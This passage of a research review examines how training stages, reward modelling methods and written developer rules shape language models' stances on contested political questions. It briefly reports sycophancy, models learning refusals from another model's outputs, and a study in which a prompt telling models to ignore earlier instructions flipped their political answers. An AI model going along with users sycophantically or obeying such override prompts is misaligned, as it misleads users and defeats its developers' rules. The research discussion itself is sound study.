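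Two studies of related behavior also find large changes before preference training begins. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often language models, when asked for a one-word choice, gave the most common answer among such models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning raised this share from 23% to 54%, and later stages changed it little. These choices are closer to taste than to politics. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, using questions that include political and philosophical opinions. Sycophancy scores were already higher after fine-tuning than in the base models. A sycophantic model can take opposite stances with different users, which a study would miss if it asked each question without including a user's opinion.

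Averages across topics can also hide movement. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with US politicians and voters and found that many models looked moderate only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics canceled out.

### Written rules

Developers can also influence stances through written rules, such as an instruction to stay neutral on politics. None of these studies isolates the effect of such rules, which is hard to separate from the effect of training data. A rule may guide the people who write example answers, the raters who compare responses, or an AI judge. Developers may also put a rule in the model's prompt, where it changes answers without any training.

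Rules may even pass from one company's model to another's. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality mainly to refusals by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that produced many of its answers. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse certain questions, a Llama model fine-tuned on those conversations would learn to refuse them without being given the rule. The apparent effect of the fine-tuning data would then be an effect of OpenAI's policy.

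Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, it flipped 58% of the relevant answers from those that were politically neutral after both stages, 14% from those that favored Democrats after both, and 2% from those that favored Republicans after both. A prompt can therefore override a neutral stance much more easily than a firmly trained one. Because the instruction was adversarial, the result may not apply to a developer's standing rule.

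### Contested and consensus prompts in the same run

None of these studies compares movement on contested and consensus prompts within one training run, which would be the direct test of uneven optimization. Bhatia and colleagues selected value-laden questions and had no consensus prompts for comparison. Liu and colleagues varied the level of disagreement, but used a separate run for each mixture. Amplification persisted when they added general task data to the opinion data, but this doesn't show whether answers to the general tasks moved further than answers to the opinion questions.

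Such a test should measure changes in log-odds as well as in probability. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 99% to 99.33% are both changes of about 0.41 in log-odds, but the first is about 30 times as large in percentage points. If the test measured only probability, answers to contested prompts could appear to move more only because the model had already learned the answers to consensus prompts.

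Training on other prompts can also change a model's stances. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on larger models' answers to tasks such as grade-school math, with no opinion questions in the data. The small models still moved toward the political leanings of the models they learned from. A model's stance on a contested prompt could therefore change during RLHF even if every answer to that prompt earned the same reward. To detect this, researchers would need a second run without the contested prompts, so they could subtract the movement caused by everything else.

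## What could replace one pooled score on contested prompts

When raters split evenly over a handgun ban, a pooled score leaves the model's stance to the reference policy and the side effects of training on other prompts. Developers could instead estimate both the average rating of an answer and how much raters' opinions of it vary. They could also keep the individual votes and combine them by another rule, or write down what a good answer to a contested question looks like and reward that. An even vote is hard for all of these methods because they need information beyond the vote to justify preferring one answer.

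### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible values. In the simplest version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that the values raters place on the response follow a bell curve. If the values of A and B are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)². The loss on a comparison that A won is

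−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values.

The spreads also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

The variance and the average are both over responses. An r² of 1 means the responses explain all the variation in value, and a lower r² means more of it comes from hidden context. On the relabeled Anthropic data, the bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

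The ten-value version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same datasets. Both versions therefore detected the mixture, but an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one and unmixed data in the other. A developer can't tell from a single r² whether raters disagree, and needs to compare it with the r² for a comparable dataset.

A developer can also use the spread to make the reward more cautious, scoring each response with a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the value that the response's score exceeds 99% of the time, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. On the earlier jailbreak test, the ten-value version scored this way rated the harmful response higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard reward model, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using the low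 quantile, since scoring with the mean of the same distribution rated the harmful response higher 32% of the time.

In the earlier handgun example, each partisan answer was worth 1 to one camp and 0 to the other, and a neutral overview was worth 0.8 to both. If a reward model had learned those means and spreads, the cautious score would be 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.5, or −0.66, for either partisan answer and 0.8 for the overview. The two partisan answers would still tie, but training would strongly favor the overview.

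Caution can also hurt a minority. Telling students about the Pell Grant had a value of 1 for 20% of customers and −0.05 for the rest. The mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.42. The cautious score is −0.82, below the 0 for leaving the information out, even though nobody loses more than 0.05. This happens because a bell curve is symmetric, so a large benefit to a few people increases the estimated chance that others might suffer a large loss. The ten-value version could avoid this mistake, but only if the data revealed the shape of the distribution.

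### What it takes to learn the spread

The data on a single pair provide no information about the spread. If the vote is 50:50, the loss is lowest when μ(A) = μ(B), whatever the two standard deviations are, because Φ(0) is always one half.

Comparisons with other responses can help. Suppose raters also compare a partisan answer with a poor, an average and an excellent overview, whose scores have means of −1, 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5. The table shows how often the partisan answer would win if its mean score were 0, and how often another ordinary overview with the same mean would win.

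| Opponent | Ordinary overview, σ = 0.5 | Partisan answer, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor overview | 92% | 69% |
| Average overview | 50% | 50% |
| Excellent overview | 8% | 31% |

Both answers tie with the average overview, but the partisan one loses more often to the poor overview and wins more often against the excellent one. The reward model can capture the larger spread from this pattern, but not its cause. An ordinary overview would have the same win rates as the partisan answer if it were so tedious that raters guessed in 56% of its comparisons. If every pair in the set splits evenly, as in the handgun example with error-free raters, the other comparisons don't help either.

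Tie options and strength ratings provide information about the spread even on one pair. The reward model in *Diverging Preferences* predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and assumes that an annotator calls a tie if the difference in value is less than 0.5, reports a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and reports a significant preference if it is larger. The model then learns to match the shares of annotators who gave each label. For an evenly split pair, the expected shares depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference:

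| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A forced choice would give 50:50 in both rows, but the labels make indifference and polarization easy to distinguish.

The improvement on real data was modest. On the earlier test of detecting substantially divided pairs, the new model scored an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref, compared with 0.46 for a standard reward model trained on majority labels and 0.50 for guessing. Much of the paper's headline gain of 0.16 comes from the baseline doing worse than guessing. A related model that predicts the full distribution of helpfulness ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

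The new model, which uses the extra labels, predicted annotators' choices about as well as the standard one. The original bell-curve loss, which ignores ties and strength of preference, did worse at both tasks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the labels, because the new model also allows the values of two responses to be correlated. It estimates this correlation from the share of ties, so the estimate can't be negative, even though it should be for two opposing arguments about handguns.

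Both studies tested reward models, not policies trained on their scores. Even a perfect detector would only identify which prompts raters disagree on. The cautious score favors answers that nobody strongly dislikes, but the raters didn't ask for disagreement to be handled that way.

### Combining the votes by another rule

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The paper treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that its answer is preferred. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half of the time.

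In practice, the game includes the usual KL penalty, and Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies that equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, an older idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

A training step works much like one in RLHF:

1. The policy writes a response, and an opponent writes another.
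2. The preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins.
3. The algorithm subtracts one half from this chance, then subtracts the penalty for leaving the reference policy.
4. It reinforces the response if the result is positive and discourages it if the result is negative.

The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In a summarization experiment judged by a large language model, the version that did best against standard RLHF won about 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair because the two methods learned from different models of preference.

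Nash learning can use information that a pooled score discards. In the earlier cycle, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 70:30, and all three got the same reward. Suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against this policy, C wins 64% of the time, A 50% and B 36%, so training moves the policy toward C. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

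The mixture also changes only slightly when the makeup of the raters does. Munos and colleagues describe three camps of raters whose preferences form a similar cycle. If one camp shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% of raters, the equilibrium changes to roughly 35%, 35% and 30%. RLHF without a penalty would give only one response, and a small change in the other direction would switch it to a different one.

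On an evenly split pair there is no cycle to use. Every policy wins exactly half the time against every other, so the game is as flat as the pooled reward. Subtracting one half from the chance of winning leaves zero, and only the penalty remains. The model that argued for a ban in 70% of its answers before training still does so afterwards. (Preference matching would bring it to 50%, but only because it drops the reference policy.)

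Close votes remain weak too. With two responses and a share p of raters preferring A, the push on the log-odds of A is

q(1 − q) · (p − 1/2)

where q is the policy's probability of giving A. A 90:10 vote therefore pushes 40 times as hard as a 51:49 vote, compared with 55 times under the pooled score. The imbalance shrinks a little because a chance of winning can't exceed 1, while a margin can grow without limit.

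Nash learning does worse on the handgun question in one respect. The neutral overview tied with both well-written partisan answers, but adding two badly written ones to the comparisons gave it a lead in the pooled score. Nash learning uses a preference model that judges each pair separately, so this lead disappears once the policy stops giving the bad answers. Ignoring irrelevant alternatives is usually an advantage, but here it removes the only evidence that the overview is a good compromise.

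No other rule based on pairwise vote shares would do better when every pair is tied. Siththaranjan and colleagues show why by reshuffling rankings, and their argument applies directly to the handgun example. In one population, half of the raters rank the answers supporting, neutral, opposing from first to last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another population, half rank them neutral, supporting, opposing, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, even though everyone's second choice is the neutral answer in the first and the supporting answer in the second.

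Full rankings from each rater would distinguish these cases. A rule that gave 10 points for first place, 8 for second and 0 for last would choose the neutral answer in the first population, with an average of 8 points against 5 for each partisan answer. A rule that gave only 2 points for second place would rank the neutral answer last, so the developer would still have to decide how many points a second choice should get. Knowing each rater's group, as Personalized GRPO assumes, would also help, but the developer would then have to decide how to weigh the groups.

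### Rewarding a written target

A developer can avoid the tied vote by choosing the kind of answer to reward. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, do this to reduce what they call covert political bias. A model shows this bias when it treats matching left-wing and right-wing topics differently without stating an opinion, for example by criticizing one religion freely and hedging about another.

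They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two kinds of prompt. An open prompt is a request to "tell me about" a topic. A directed prompt is a question about how good or how bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. An AI judge scores answers to open and directed prompts by different criteria.

For open prompts, the judge first receives two example answers to the same prompt, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced, and separately rates how helpful the answer is. The reward is the points for balance multiplied by the points for helpfulness.

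| Answer to an open prompt | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken | any | 0 | 0 |

Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing answers still earn the same reward, as they would after an even vote. But both now score 9 points below a balanced answer, so the reward is no longer flat. As with any reward, this helps only if the policy sometimes produces a balanced answer.

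For directed prompts, a second judge considers only helpfulness. It penalizes refusals and heavy hedging and rewards a direct, thoughtful answer, whichever side the user asked about. Phan and colleagues train on both balance and helpfulness in one run because rewarding only balance would encourage the model to hedge everything, and rewarding only helpfulness would encourage it to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests.

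They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 500 prompts of each kind, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For the evaluation, GPT-5.5 judged answers on 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. "Sentiment consistency" measures how similarly a model frames the two topics in a pair, and "helpfulness consistency" is the average helpfulness of its answers.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
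|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The last two rows compare Claude with and without the instructions on political topics that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website. The instructions made Claude's framing more consistent but its answers less helpful. Training improved both measures for Qwen.

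These results show that about 1,000 prompts can substantially change how a model handles contested topics when the reward has a clear peak. They are weaker evidence that people would find the answers fair, because AI judges supplied both the training rewards and the scores. The trained model had the highest average score under all four judges, but its sentiment consistency ranged from 45% to 62% across them. One of the five evaluation templates also closely matches the directed training prompts. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both.

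A public test from Anthropic is more convincing because it uses different prompts and compares the two sides. On that test, the share of request pairs that the model handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%.

Training also moved the model's own policy preferences toward the center, although it wasn't rewarded for its choices between policies. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between US policy proposals and placed it on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Another language model simulated the politicians' policy positions. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, which is still well to the left of the midpoint.

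### Developers' own rules

OpenAI has published a target of this kind. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and describes an automated way to measure bias. The stated default is objectivity, "with the user in control." OpenAI bases this on its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave.

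*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists two rules from an older edition of the spec. The model should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. These rules resemble the two halves of consistency training, which rewards balance when the user asks an open question and equal help for either side when the user asks for one. But a published rule doesn't show how a company applies it in training or how strongly the company rewards compliance.

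Critics doubt that such rules are as neutral as they sound. OpenAI's post includes an operational definition of bias, so the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* is unfair to complain that the company never defines it. The article's stronger point is that the tests look for behaviors such as voicing personal opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. A model could avoid all of these and still get the facts wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that a model can't supply "important context" without entering the controversy, because people also disagree about which context is important.

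### Who should choose the target

The best argument for a written target is that a flat reward isn't neutral either, since it preserves the bias of the reference policy. A written target makes the developer's influence visible, so outsiders can criticize the target and test whether the model follows it. It can also distinguish a dispute about values from a factual question that many raters got wrong, which vote shares can't do.

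The main argument against it is that a few companies would decide what counts as a fair answer for a very large number of people. The decision can also be hidden in technical details. In consistency training, "balanced" means halfway between two AI-written examples, so pairing a mild left-wing example with an extreme right-wing one would shift the midpoint to the right. Phan and colleagues recognize this risk and checked four models as possible sources of examples. They found that 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs were too similar to be useful, while 98% of Gemini's were usable. They didn't test examples written by people.

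The midpoint may also be the wrong target. The researchers' list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, or giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. Yet their filter selects topics that have a left-wing and a right-wing side, whether or not the evidence favors one of them. On whether humans are warming the climate, for example, an answer halfway between the two examples could be less accurate than a scientist or a careful reader would accept. Phan and colleagues say that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending a policy. Their example uses language models to simulate the citizens, which would again leave people out of the decision.

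A developer could choose the rule and let raters determine which answers satisfy it. Suppose raters from both camps score each answer from 0 to 1, as in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, and the reward is the lower of the two camps' averages. In the handgun example, the neutral overview earns 0.8 and each partisan answer earns 0. The reward is strong because it uses each rater's camp and how much each rater likes an answer, which anonymous votes don't record. It also gives each camp a veto. If members of one camp scored the overview at 0 in protest, all three answers would earn 0 and the reward would be flat again.
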